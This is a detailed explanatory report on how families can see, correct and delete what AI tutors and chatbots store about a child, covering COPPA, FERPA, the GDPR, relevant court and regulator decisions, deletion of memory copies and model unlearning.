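Maya and her father cannot challenge a note, or check that a company deleted it on time, unless they know it exists. COPPA, FERPA and the GDPR all let families ask what a product has stored. The laws differ on who must answer, how quickly, and whether the answer must include a guess such as "may have dyscalculia".

### What a family can demand

COPPA gives the right to parents. Section 312.6 of the Rule, eCFR's *Right of parent to review personal information provided by a child*, requires a company to describe the types of personal information it collects from children and give a parent who asks a way to review what it collected from their child. The company must verify that the person asking is a parent, without unduly burdening the parent. The section sets no deadline in days. It also gives no right to correct anything, so a parent who finds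 a mistake can only tell the company to delete the information or stop using it. The company may then end the child's access, subject to the rule against requiring more information than an activity needs.

The right covers information "collected from the child", and COPPA leaves unclear whether that includes inferences. On the narrow reading, the maker of Maya's home chatbot would have to show her father her ratio mistakes and her remark about timed tests, but not what the chatbot inferred from them. The FTC's 2024 proposal offers some support for a wider reading. It left inferred data out of the definition of personal information, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to FTC on Proposed Update to the COPPA Rule* quotes a passage saying that such data "could fall within COPPA's scope" if a company combined it with other personal information. A chatbot combines the two whenever it saves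 an inference under a child's account.

The school tutor's memory file is probably an education record, and if so, FERPA applies to it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a school must let a parent inspect the records within a reasonable period, and at most 45 days after the request. It must also respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret them. This duty to explain is the closest American federal law comes to letting Maya's father ask why the tutor wrote a note. The school can meet its duty to allow inspection by letting him read the file on a screen in the office, and normally has to send a copy only if he could not otherwise inspect it.

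He can also ask the school to amend a record that he believes is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of Maya's privacy. If the school refuses, eCFR's *What Are the Procedures for Amending Education Records?* requires it to offer him a hearing. A school official may run the hearing if they have no direct interest in the outcome. He may present evidence and bring a lawyer at his own expense, and the school must give written reasons based only on the evidence at the hearing. If he loses, he can add a statement of disagreement, which the school must keep and disclose with the contested entry.

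Under the Education Department's guidance, parents cannot use this procedure to challenge a grade or someone's opinion. This exception protects the judgement of teachers and other staff. A school might argue that it also covers the dyscalculia note, but no member of staff formed that opinion or wrote the note, and quite possibly none had read it.

The GDPR goes further. Article 15 entitles Maya to a copy of her data and to be told why it is used, who receives it, how long the organisation plans to keep it and, if she did not supply it, where it came from. Under the EDPB's guidelines, this right expressly covers data that an organisation has inferred, such as the results of an algorithm. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. The organisation must respond within one month, which it can extend by two more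 if requests are complex or numerous. The UK has kept the same rights, and many English state schools must also show parents their child's educational record within 15 school days.

| Law | Who must answer | Deadline | Correction | Inferred notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | The company that collected the information | None in days | No right, only deletion or an end to use | Uncertain |
| FERPA | The school, including for records a vendor keeps for it | 45 days at most | Request, hearing, then a statement of disagreement | Covered if they are in an education record |
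| GDPR | The controller | One month, or three in some cases | Right to correct or complete the data | Covered |

### When the school and the vendor each send the family to the other

Suppose Maya's father asks the tutor's vendor for her file, and the vendor tells him to ask the school. If the school authorised the collection on parents' behalf, the vendor can cite FTC guidance under which it shows pupils' data to the school (summarised in Franczek's *FTC Updates Guidance FAQs for the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act*). The school then tells him it cannot open the vendor's database.

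FERPA also covers records that someone else maintains for the school, so the school must respond to a request to see them even when a vendor holds them. The school has 45 days from the day it receives the request, even if the vendor takes 40 of them to reply. A school should write a deadline for the vendor into the contract, perhaps ten days, and test the process with one pupil's file before the whole class starts using the AI tutor.

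In August and October 2023, a father in Austria asked for the data that Microsoft 365 Education, a package that includes Word and Teams, had processed about his daughter. Her school gave him only basic information, and Microsoft referred him to whoever operated the software for the school. In June 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on the girl's behalf against the school, the regional education directorate, the education ministry and Microsoft Corporation.

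In October 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), upheld the complaint against the school, the ministry and Microsoft, but not against the directorate, which had no influence on the software. It found that the school, which had chosen the product, and the ministry, which had made it available, were jointly responsible for its use. Microsoft might be only a processor when it supplied the software, but it was a controller for data it used for its own purposes. Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary handled the European service, but the authority disagreed because the American parent developed the product and set the group's policies.

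The authority gave the school and the ministry ten weeks to disclose the girl's files, messages, log data and cookie data, and to say what had gone to Microsoft. It gave Microsoft four weeks to disclose the data it had used for its own purposes. Microsoft also had to explain what it meant by purposes such as "business modelling" and "energy efficiency", and whether it had passed her data to other companies, including LinkedIn and OpenAI. OpenAI's service had appeared in the girl's log data, but the authority did not find that Microsoft had sent OpenAI anything. All three had to check for data from unnecessary cookies and delete any they found.

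The reasoning applies well to an AI tutor. The school and the ministry could not excuse an incomplete answer by saying they had no access to the data, because Microsoft had to help them and would have had to even if it were only a processor. A general list of cookies was inadequate because nothing in it related to this pupil. The Datenschutzbehörde also found Microsoft's explanations too abstract, and held that the wording had to be clearer still because the girl was a minor. Even the ministry's representatives had been unable to explain "business modelling" at the hearing. If a vendor told Maya it stored "learning insights to improve outcomes", that explanation would also be too abstract.

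The decision did not concern AI memory or conclusions about a pupil, and it may be overturned. noyb's case log, *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, records that Microsoft appealed on 11 November 2025 and still listed the case as pending in January 2026. That month the authority decided a second complaint, about cookies that Microsoft had placed on a pupil's devices without consent. noyb (2026) reports that the authority gave Microsoft four weeks to stop tracking her.

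The family in the first case waited more than two years for a decision on a request that an organisation should by law answer within a month. noyb argues that schools can hardly tell families what happens to their data when the supplier has not told the schools. The decision doesn't remove that difficulty, but it makes the school and the supplier, rather than the family, responsible for dealing with it.

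### What a product can show

The memory entries and summaries a product stores are easy to show because they are ordinary text. A mastery estimate is a number, so it needs a short explanation. "Ratios: 0.41" means little to Maya until someone tells her that the tutor estimates a 41% chance that she has mastered ratios.

Maya's father would learn nothing from reading embeddings, the lists of numbers used to search old chats. But the product normally keeps each passage of chat with its embedding, because it needs the text for the prompt, so it can show him the passage. Researchers have reconstructed short texts from embeddings alone, so a company should not treat them as harmless just because people cannot read them. Model weights are harder to show him because they contain no separate entry about Maya.

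The memory page, where a parent would naturally look, can be badly incomplete, as Jarin and colleagues found when they planted invented details in several chatbots. Even a complete page would leave out the history of each note. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of what AI companions tell users about themselves, points out that users can see a memory's contents at one moment, but not what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. Maya's father could not tell whether a note was a guess the tutor made last night or one it had strengthened every week since September.

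Asking the chatbot often reveals more, as it did in those tests, but the researchers knew what they had planted and asked about each detail by name. An open question such as "What do you know about Maya?" gives the search much less to match. The application may pass only a few notes to the model, which cannot report the others and may also make something up. So her father would learn about the dyscalculia note most reliably by asking about dyscalculia, which he has no reason to do unless he already suspects the note exists.

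A visible note can also mislead readers about its source. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) replayed conversation histories to two personal agents and examined their long-term memory. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, the agents had recorded 86–100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. Suppose the chatbot once wrote "this could be a sign of dyscalculia" and Maya went on to the next problem. Her file might then read "has dyscalculia", and her father would reasonably assume she had said so.

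Companies often have the data to prevent this misunderstanding. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used records from ChatGPT users in which each memory update could be matched to its conversation and to the user's message at that moment. If outsiders can match them using a user's records, the company could show the match on the memory page.

### A request about the dyscalculia note

Suppose Maya complains that the tutor gives her only easy ratio problems, and her father wonders why. On 1 October he writes to the school and to the maker of the home chatbot. He should ask specifically for memory entries, summaries, saved passages of chat, skill estimates and anything the system concluded about her, with the date and basis of each conclusion, rather than just for her "data".

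In the United States, the school must let him inspect the tutor's file by 15 November, but the chatbot company has no fixed deadline. If the company deletes the note before it answers, it may reply, under the FTC's guidance, that it no longer has the information. A school may not destroy a record while a parent's request to see it is outstanding. In Europe, both answers would be due by 1 November, or by 1 January if the organisations could justify an extension.

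Seeing the words "may have dyscalculia" would not help him much. He needs to know that the tutor wrote them on 12 September after nine wrong answers on ratios, three reversed digits and a remark about timed tests, and that no person had reviewed them. He might then remember that Maya did most of those problems on a phone with a cracked screen. FERPA requires schools to explain records, so the school should give him this information if the vendor kept it. COPPA imposes no similar duty, so the chatbot company could show him the note, if it showed him anything, without explaining its basis.

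Finding out what the note changed is harder. The tutor's records may show that the share of easy ratio problems rose after 12 September. That would be good evidence of the note's effect but not proof, since her wrong answers alone could have caused the increase. None of the three laws clearly entitles him to a list of the replies or exercises that a note influenced.

The GDPR requires organisations to explain the logic of automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used. Choosing an easier exercise for Maya is probably not significant enough to trigger this duty, but moving her to a lower maths set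 because of the note, without a teacher's judgement, might be.

The note is difficult to correct because "may have" is very hard to prove false. Almost anyone who gets ratios wrong *may* have dyscalculia. FERPA's word "misleading" helps, since a guess can mislead a teacher without being strictly untrue. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a trainee accountant's exam script. It held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but that he could not use the right of correction to change his wrong answers, because they accurately showed what he had known. Likewise, Maya could dispute the tutor's conclusion about her ratio mistakes but could not have the mistakes themselves rewritten.

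If an assessment has ruled out dyscalculia, the school should remove the note. If nobody has assessed her, her father can at least have a statement added: "No qualified person has assessed Maya, and she did these problems on a damaged phone." The tutor must include that statement in the prompt whenever it inserts the note. Otherwise the correction would meet the legal requirement but have no effect on her exercises, because the model would still receive only the guess.

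A good correction would remove the guess about dyscalculia and bar the tutor from drawing conclusions about learning disorders, which would stop it from writing the same note after her next bad week. Replacing the note with "does not have dyscalculia" would be a mistake, because nobody knows that either, and it would still be a statement about her health.

The note could also reach the special education process, for instance if a teacher attached it to a referral. eCFR's *Access rights* then requires the school to let her father inspect the records before any meeting about an individualized education program, the plan that sets out a disabled pupil's support, even if the meeting falls well within the 45 days. He could then challenge the guess before anyone relied on it.

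### What a better right would add

A family that can see only the current text of a note has to work out where it came from, when it was recorded and how the system turned the original information into the note. Ding and colleagues call these details "provenance" and list it among the properties a memory needs if anyone is to govern it. They found that research has concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, so many products may have to add these fields from scratch.

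For the dyscalculia note, provenance would mean a date, a label reading "the system's guess", and a link to the answers and remarks behind it. These are easy to add because the software already has the information when it writes the note. The privacy objection is that the company must keep the source to show it later, so a right meant to protect Maya could become a reason to store her remark about panicking for as long as any conclusion drawn from it. The source could also mention a classmate, or something she does not want her father to read. The company should therefore keep the date, the label and a brief description such as "mistakes in homework", and delete the original words on their own schedule. If it can no longer give even a brief basis for a sensitive guess, it should delete the guess.

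A log of uses would show when the product relied on a note. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for developers who work with AI coding agents, does something close to this. After each task, it reports whether each stored item the agent received was violated, shaped the work, did not apply, or had no visible effect. The tool draws these verdicts from what the agent cites and from a separate review of the exchange, which looks for effects and violations the agent did not mention. It labels the source of each verdict. In the paper's example, the review found that an agent had entered a payment as 12.5, against a stored instruction. After the developer made the instruction mandatory, the agent entered 1250 cents.

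A tutor could use the same method, but logging which notes went into a prompt is much easier than logging whether they changed the reply. The application inserts the notes itself, so it can record them exactly with one line in a database. To judge whether a note changed the reply, another model has to read the exchange, and its judgement can be wrong. A company could test the effect more directly by generating the reply again without the note and comparing the two, though that roughly doubles the cost of each reply tested. It could reasonably record every insertion and check the effects only for notes about health or feelings, or when a family asks.

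A log can also become a new record of the child. If the tutor used the dyscalculia note in 30 replies a week, a 12-week term would produce 360 entries. If each entry included the full reply, the log would be a transcript of Maya's maths lessons that anyone with access could read. Her father could see what went wrong from a summary such as "Used 360 times since 12 September, mostly to choose easier ratio problems", and the company could delete the individual entries after counting them.

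The last addition is an explanation that a child can read. European law already requires clear language for children, as the Austrian authority stressed, but a simple sentence can still worry a 12-year-old. For Maya, the tutor might write: "You got some ratio questions wrong and typed a few numbers backwards. The tutor's software guessed that you might find numbers harder than most people do. Nobody has checked this, and it could easily be wrong." That is clear, but she may remember the guess for much longer than the warning that it could be wrong. A school should have a teacher go through such a note with her, though she can read the one about fractions alone.

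Explanations like this need not cost much if the vendor writes a template for each kind of note. A model could write a new explanation each time, which would be more flexible, but it might give a plausible reason unrelated to how the system produced the note. Vendors may also object that explanations reveal trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice did not accept that as an automatic ground for refusal and said that a regulator or court should weigh trade secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. A list of the answers behind Maya's note would reveal very little about how the tutor's software works.

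All these additions make a memory file more informative, and so more harmful if the wrong person sees it. An estranged parent, an older brother or a classmate with Maya's password could learn far more from a note with its sources than from the note alone. The FTC suggests that a company give parents a password or PIN when they consent, so that it can recognise them later without more documents. COPPA also protects a company from liability if it discloses a child's information to the wrong person despite following reasonable procedures in good faith, which gives it little reason to do more than the minimum. A PIN is enough for an ordinary skills record, but a company should check again who is asking before it releases a guess about a disorder and the remarks behind it.

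## Deleting a memory and what remains afterwards

Suppose Maya and her father find "says she panics in timed tests" on the home chatbot's memory page, and both want it gone. They need a right to deletion rather than correction, because she did say it. To delete it, the company has to find every copy.

### Who can demand deletion

Europe has the strongest right to erasure. Article 17 of the GDPR lists six grounds, and Maya needs only one. Most apply at any age, for example that the company no longer needs the data, or that she has withdrawn the consent it relied on. One ground specifically protects children by covering data that a company collected in connection with offering an online service directly to a child. Maya would not have to show that the note was wrong or had harmed her. According to the regulation's explanatory text, someone who consented as a child without fully understanding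 the risks can still use the right as an adult, so at 25 Maya could make the company erase what she typed at 12.

The children's ground may not apply to every chatbot. It refers to Article 8, the rule on children's consent, so a company that relies on legitimate interests could argue that the ground doesn't cover it. Maya could then object to the processing, and the company would have to erase the note unless it had overriding grounds to keep it. A wish to personalise answers would hardly outweigh a 12-year-old's interest in having a remark about her nerves deleted.

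Article 17 has exceptions, including for legal claims, some research and tasks in the public interest. A state school that relies on its public task can refuse to erase data it needs for that task. This exception would probably cover Maya's record on fractions but not the note about panic. An organisation that erases data must also report the erasure to everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

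According to the Federal Trade Commission's summary of the COPPA Rule, a parent in the United States can have a company delete the information it collected from a child and prevent further use or collection. This right fits the panic note better than the dyscalculia guess, because Maya typed the remark herself. As with the right to see the data, the Rule sets no deadline and only her father can use this one, so Maya could not rely on it herself even at 25.

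FERPA gives no general right to erasure. Its right to request an amendment is little help with the tutor's copy of the note, because the note accurately reports what Maya typed. Her father could argue that the note is misleading because it omits that she said it once, on the night before a test, but the school could resolve that objection by adding the date. The school may still choose to delete the note, and a contract such as the AFT–Microsoft standard can give pupils a power to erase that federal law does not provide.

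### Where the copies are

Suppose Maya typed the remark in January, during a long chat about ratios, and the chatbot saved it as a note. In February it used the note to write a revision plan, which she kept as a file. It later used the remark in a general summary that described her as "anxious about maths". On 1 March her father starts deleting. Assume the chatbot follows the rules OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT.

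Deleting the memory entry stops the chatbot from using it to personalise later answers, although logs of the deleted entry may last until 31 March. ChatGPT also has a weaker option, "Don't mention this again", which makes the subject come up less often but leaves the source in place.

The January chat is a separate copy, and deleting either the chat or the entry leaves the other, so OpenAI tells users to delete both. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days. The promise does not cover chats that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified and separated from the account. If Maya deleted the chat, she would also lose its explanation of ratios. Archiving it would keep both the explanation and the remark.

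The revision plan remains if her father deletes only the February chat, because ChatGPT can save files separately from the conversations that produced them. After such a file is deleted, OpenAI may keep it in backups for up to 30 more days. The AFT–Microsoft standard allows vendors a much longer backup cycle.

The general summary is easy to miss because "anxious about maths" shares no words with the original note. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone. Maya's father can edit ChatGPT's summary, but the summary does not show everything ChatGPT remembers.

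Search vectors, the embeddings that help a product find old passages, are even harder for a family to check. OpenAI's pages on memory and retention don't mention them. Some databases only mark a deleted vector as unavailable, because rebuilding the index takes longer. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested a research system and found that for 26 of 35 deleted messages, they could use the leftover vector to pick the right sentence out of 100 candidates. They also found that when mem0, an open-source memory program, deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. A developer who builds a tutor on such a program could tell parents in good faith that a note was gone while its text was still in the database.

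Finally, the remark may be in a training set if the setting that lets OpenAI train on Maya's chats was on. OpenAI says that turning the setting off does not delete saved chats, and archiving a chat does not change whether the company can train on it. OpenAI's 30-day promise does not cover any de-identified copy it has already made for training. In 2025, Google's privacy notice for Gemini had a similar exception, under which Google could keep chats selected for human review for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity.

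### How a deleted note comes back

If Maya's father deletes only the memory entry, the chatbot can write it again. A product that updates its memory from past chats will at some point reprocess the January conversation and select "I panic in timed tests" as useful. Nothing in the chat shows that the family has rejected the note, so the software treats the remark as new.

Deleting the January chat may not be enough either. In a February chat, the chatbot may have written, "Since timed tests make you panic, let's start without a clock," and the software can derive the same note from that sentence. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of deletion, under which a system must remove both the matching text and every message it derived from that text. To do this, the system must record which earlier messages it used to write each new one.

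A company could also keep a list of subjects that the chatbot must not save. A specific rule, such as "do not save Maya's panic in timed tests", would itself preserve the information it was meant to protect. A broader rule, such as "save nothing about feelings", would reveal much less and would also stop the chatbot from saving the same information in different words.

A request to forget something can create another copy of it. If Maya types "forget that I panic in timed tests", her new message repeats the remark. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how six memory systems, and language models given the whole conversation, handled such requests. It used 50 long conversations between invented users and an assistant, containing 135 requests to forget. Each conversation had a second version without the requests, so a system earned credit for forgetting a fact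 only if it would otherwise have remembered it.

A system passed a request only if the fact stayed hidden under direct and indirect questioning, unrelated memories survived, and the system could still learn similar facts. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests, and most passed none. This standard is strict because one wrong answer fails the request, but the separate scores were also poor. With one of the language models tested, mem0 recalled 90% of the facts when it had not been asked to forget them. When asked to forget them, it gave a correct "forgotten" answer in only 8.5% of cases. Another system, LangMem, did better at forgetting, at 38%, but with the same language model it also lost facts nobody had asked it to delete, including a user's street address.

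The most basic system failed because it had no way of deleting anything, so it stored the deletion request like any other message. Others failed because they compressed old messages into notes and never edited the notes. The test used artificial conversations with systems for developers, and it did not include delete buttons, which may work better. A family should use the button where there is one, and then delete any chat in which they asked for the deletion.

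### Deleting everything derived from a message

The survey by Ding and colleagues covers 269 works on retrieving stored items but only 66 on forgetting them. Some methods for forgetting rely on gradual decay, which does not satisfy a request for deletion.

Ameur and colleagues propose a method that would also remove the copies. In their largest test, they inserted 71 secrets, such as door codes, into ten long conversations and had a language model write the memory for these conversations. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and assumed that an attacker had obtained every file, including backups, and the system's current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover 70 of the 71 secrets.

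Encryption can in principle solve the problem of leftover files, because nobody can read a file once its key is gone. But giving each item its own key barely helped in this test. The attacker still recovered 67 secrets, because the model had copied them into summaries and notes with their own keys. The attacker recovered none under the proposed system, Linera, in which a note's key depends on the keys to everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying the key to Maya's January message would therefore make the panic note, the February plan and the general summary unreadable, even in backups or places nobody knew about.

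The method also destroys innocent notes that the model wrote while the deleted message was in view. If people delete a random share p of messages, a note that draws on f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 100 messages has only a 37% chance. In the test, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the notes and summaries when the model wrote them from whole sessions and earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote them from four messages at a time. The short notes also led to better answers. If a tutor writes one long weekly summary of Maya, deleting the record of her panic might also delete her fractions record. Separate short notes avoid most of that loss, and the system can rewrite the rest from the messages that remain.

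Linera does not cover copies that someone made outside the system before the request, or the same information in another message. If Maya mentioned her panic again in March, deleting the January message would not remove the later mention. Linera also does not affect model weights.

### When a court overrides deletion

A company may have to keep data that it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train AI, and other publishers joined in. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as possible evidence of copying and objected that OpenAI was deleting some of them.

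In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say that it would preserve them without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. A few days later, the court refused to reconsider the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

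According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free version of ChatGPT and most personal subscriptions, but not ChatGPT Edu or Enterprise. It also covered companies that built products on OpenAI's models, unless they had an agreement under which OpenAI kept no data. A small vendor's AI maths tutor could therefore have been included, even though neither the vendor nor the school using it was involved in the lawsuit.

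OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved two weeks later. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users are. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had stored the older data securely and that only a small legal and security team could access it. If a child in Ohio deleted a chat in June 2025, a copy may therefore still exist. OpenAI no longer has to keep a copy for a child in Vienna, unless the account is linked to a listed domain.

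The agreement sets no date for deleting these copies, and the lawsuit continues. The court has also made OpenAI hand over other logs. In January 2026 it upheld orders to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified chats (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026), and in March it ordered the company to produce 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

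Courts need the power to stop deletion, because a company could otherwise destroy evidence by following its usual deletion schedule. But the order was much broader than the dispute required. A child's remark about timed tests is very unlikely to show whether ChatGPT copied a newspaper. The court could have ordered OpenAI to keep a random sample, or excluded accounts that OpenAI believed belonged to minors. European law also lets organisations keep data they need for legal claims, though an American court order does not by itself count as a legal obligation under the exceptions in Article 17.

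### Why removal from a trained model is harder

A trained model has no separate entry for Maya that a company could delete. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to better predict the next piece of text, and each adjustment changes many weights that the model also uses for other things.

A model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them word for word. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2021 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text, picked out passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability, and confirmed that more than 600 of them came from its training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Later work by Carlini's group found that larger models memorise more, and that a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data.

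The risk from Maya's remark is therefore small if it appeared once. Thousands of children type something like "I panic in timed tests", so a model that produced the sentence would reveal nothing about her. The risk is greater if her chats repeatedly connect the remark with her full name, her school and her chess team.

The surest way to remove a minor's chats from a trained model is to retrain it from scratch without them. For a large model this can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so no company would do it for each request. A company can leave deleted chats out of its next model at little extra cost, but the old model may stay in use for months or years. If the company has published the old model's weights, it cannot recall them.

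In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The company divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. If it divides the data into 20 parts and all of Maya's chats are in one, it has to retrain only that part's model, on about 5% of the data. It can reduce the retraining further by storing intermediate versions of the model and restarting from the last one saved before her chats were used.

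The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 children ask for deletion at the same time and their chats are in randomly chosen parts, the company has to retrain an average of about 13 of the 20 models. Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.6 times on shopping records and 2.5 times on images of house numbers, but only 1.4 times on a harder image task. Each model also learns from less data, which tends to make the answers worse. SISA is better suited to a small model that predicts which exercise a pupil needs next than to the large language model behind a chatbot.

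Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts it further. In a simple version, the company has two sets of text, one to keep and one to forget. It then changes the weights to reduce

L(keep) − λL(forget)

where L is the model's prediction error on each set and λ determines how strongly to push the unwanted text out. The model gets worse at predicting Maya's chats while staying good at everything else. This takes a small fraction of the time that retraining takes, but a model can stop producing a fact without having lost it.

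### Whether unlearned data can be recovered

Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned material in several ways. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that compressing a model can be enough to bring it back. They used methods that make a model forget news articles or books while trying to preserve its general ability. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing each weight in four bits. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of the change. Companies often compress models this way to save money, so they could restore the material by accident.

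A little more training can also reverse unlearning. In 2025, Zora Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods for removing dangerous knowledge and found that even leading ones could be undone within 16 steps of additional training. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed an experiment in 2024 to rule out the possibility that such training simply teaches the model the material again. They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then asked about the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others, so the information must still have been in the weights.

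These experiments concerned books, news and general facts, which appear in training data far more often than one child's remark. Repeating them also requires access to the model's weights, which someone typing into Maya's chatbot doesn't have. The experiments are still good evidence that a company should not tell her father it has removed her data from a model just because the model no longer outputs it.

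### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators can also require a company to destroy the whole model. In 2022, the FTC reached a settlement with WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose app was used by children as young as eight. The government alleged that the companies had collected children's information without properly notifying parents or obtaining their consent. The settlement required them to pay a $1.5 million penalty, delete the information they had illegally collected from children under 13, and destroy any models or algorithms they had developed with it.

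This was the first time the FTC had used this remedy in a COPPA case, and the agency imposed a similar duty on Edmodo a year later. The remedy is a strong deterrent, because otherwise a company could collect data illegally, delete it when caught, and keep most of the benefit. But it punishes a violation and gives parents no right to demand the same thing themselves. If Maya's father had validly agreed to the training and later changed his mind, he could have her stored chats deleted, but COPPA's deletion right does not mention models. The remedy is also untested in harder cases. Destroying a weight-loss app's algorithm is much cheaper than destroying a language model that hundreds of millions of people use, and a regulator would hesitate to order the latter over a small share of the training data.

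In Europe, what Maya can have deleted depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights represent only relations between fragments of words. On that view, Maya could have her chats erased from the training set and object to an answer that mentioned her, but she would have no claim over the model.

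The EDPB took a different position that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that authorities cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or that a user could obtain such data through questions, intentionally or not. This assessment must take into account all the means that someone might reasonably use. The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with documents and tests, including attempts to extract the training data.

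The EDPB's approach fits the evidence on memorisation better, because models have been shown to reproduce some people's details. It also means that whether a model is anonymous depends on the model. A small model that predicts the next exercise from thousands of pupils' marks may well be anonymous, while a chatbot that can recite a child's address is not. Under the opinion, authorities can order a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data to erase the data concerned or, where that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the model itself.

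The opinion does not settle what a company must do when a child asks for erasure from a model that contains her data. Many companies would add a filter that blocks answers about her. The filter takes effect quickly and protects her from most users, but her data stays in the weights, and the company has to keep a record of what to block.

### What proof of deletion would require

Maya's father might test the deletion by asking the chatbot, "Do you still remember that Maya panics in timed tests?" In an ordinary chat, that question could give the chatbot the information again. ChatGPT's temporary chats are safer because he can let them use existing memories without creating new ones. But a "no" would show only that the chatbot did not retrieve the memory, and copies could remain in logs, vectors and backups.

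Better evidence would be a deletion receipt from the company. For the panic note, it should state:

- which records the company deleted, including chats, summaries and files derived from the remark
- when it removed them from active systems, and when the last backup will expire
- what it has kept, and whether the reason is a legal hold, security or de-identification
- whether it used the remark to train a model, and which models are affected
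- which other companies received the remark, and whether they have deleted it

The receipt should identify the note by a reference number, since quoting the note would create another copy. A company can write such a receipt only if it has recorded where the information went, including any copies outside the main database. Addae and colleagues list embeddings and caches among the places where a child's data may remain.

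A deletion receipt does not prove that the company deleted the data. FTC orders usually rely on reports that a company makes under penalty of perjury, which gives managers a strong reason to check but does not let anyone else inspect the servers. An independent auditor could test the process without looking at any real child's data by opening trial accounts, entering invented secrets as Ameur and colleagues did, deleting them, and searching the company's storage and backups after the promised period. If the auditor entered 50 secrets and all 50 were gone, parents would have good reason to trust the process, although it could still fail for a particular child. An audit also cannot prove that nobody copied a memory elsewhere before the deletion request.

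A model's weights alone cannot prove whether a company trained it on a particular chat, because Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training on different sets of data can lead to the same weights. An auditor would have to check the records of how the company trained the model and what data it used. The check is easiest when a company keeps children's chats out of training altogether, because it then has to prove only that a child's chats never entered the training set, not that it later removed their influence.

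## Where consent fails and what could replace it

Consent rules assume that the adult who agrees knows about the product, has read the company's explanation and could refuse. Surveys, almost all of them American, suggest that many parents are not in that position.

### What parents know and do

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports online surveys that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, ran between June and August 2025. According to K-12 Dive, they covered 1,018 parents of children in grades 6 to 12, 806 teachers of those grades and 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. Only 20% of the parents said their child's school had asked for their input about using AI. The figure was 41% among parents who had conversations with AI at least once a week and 10% among those who never did. Schools may mostly reach parents who already know the technology,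 or those parents may be more likely to notice a request.

The same surveys give a rough measure of how much parents know about technology already in use. When asked whether the school tracked students' online activity, such as their searches, emails or screens, 89% of teachers and 87% of students said yes. Only half of the parents did, while a quarter said no and a quarter were unsure. The three groups did not necessarily come from the same schools, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Teachers can be taken by surprise too, since 24% said that AI had been automatically added to a tool they already used.

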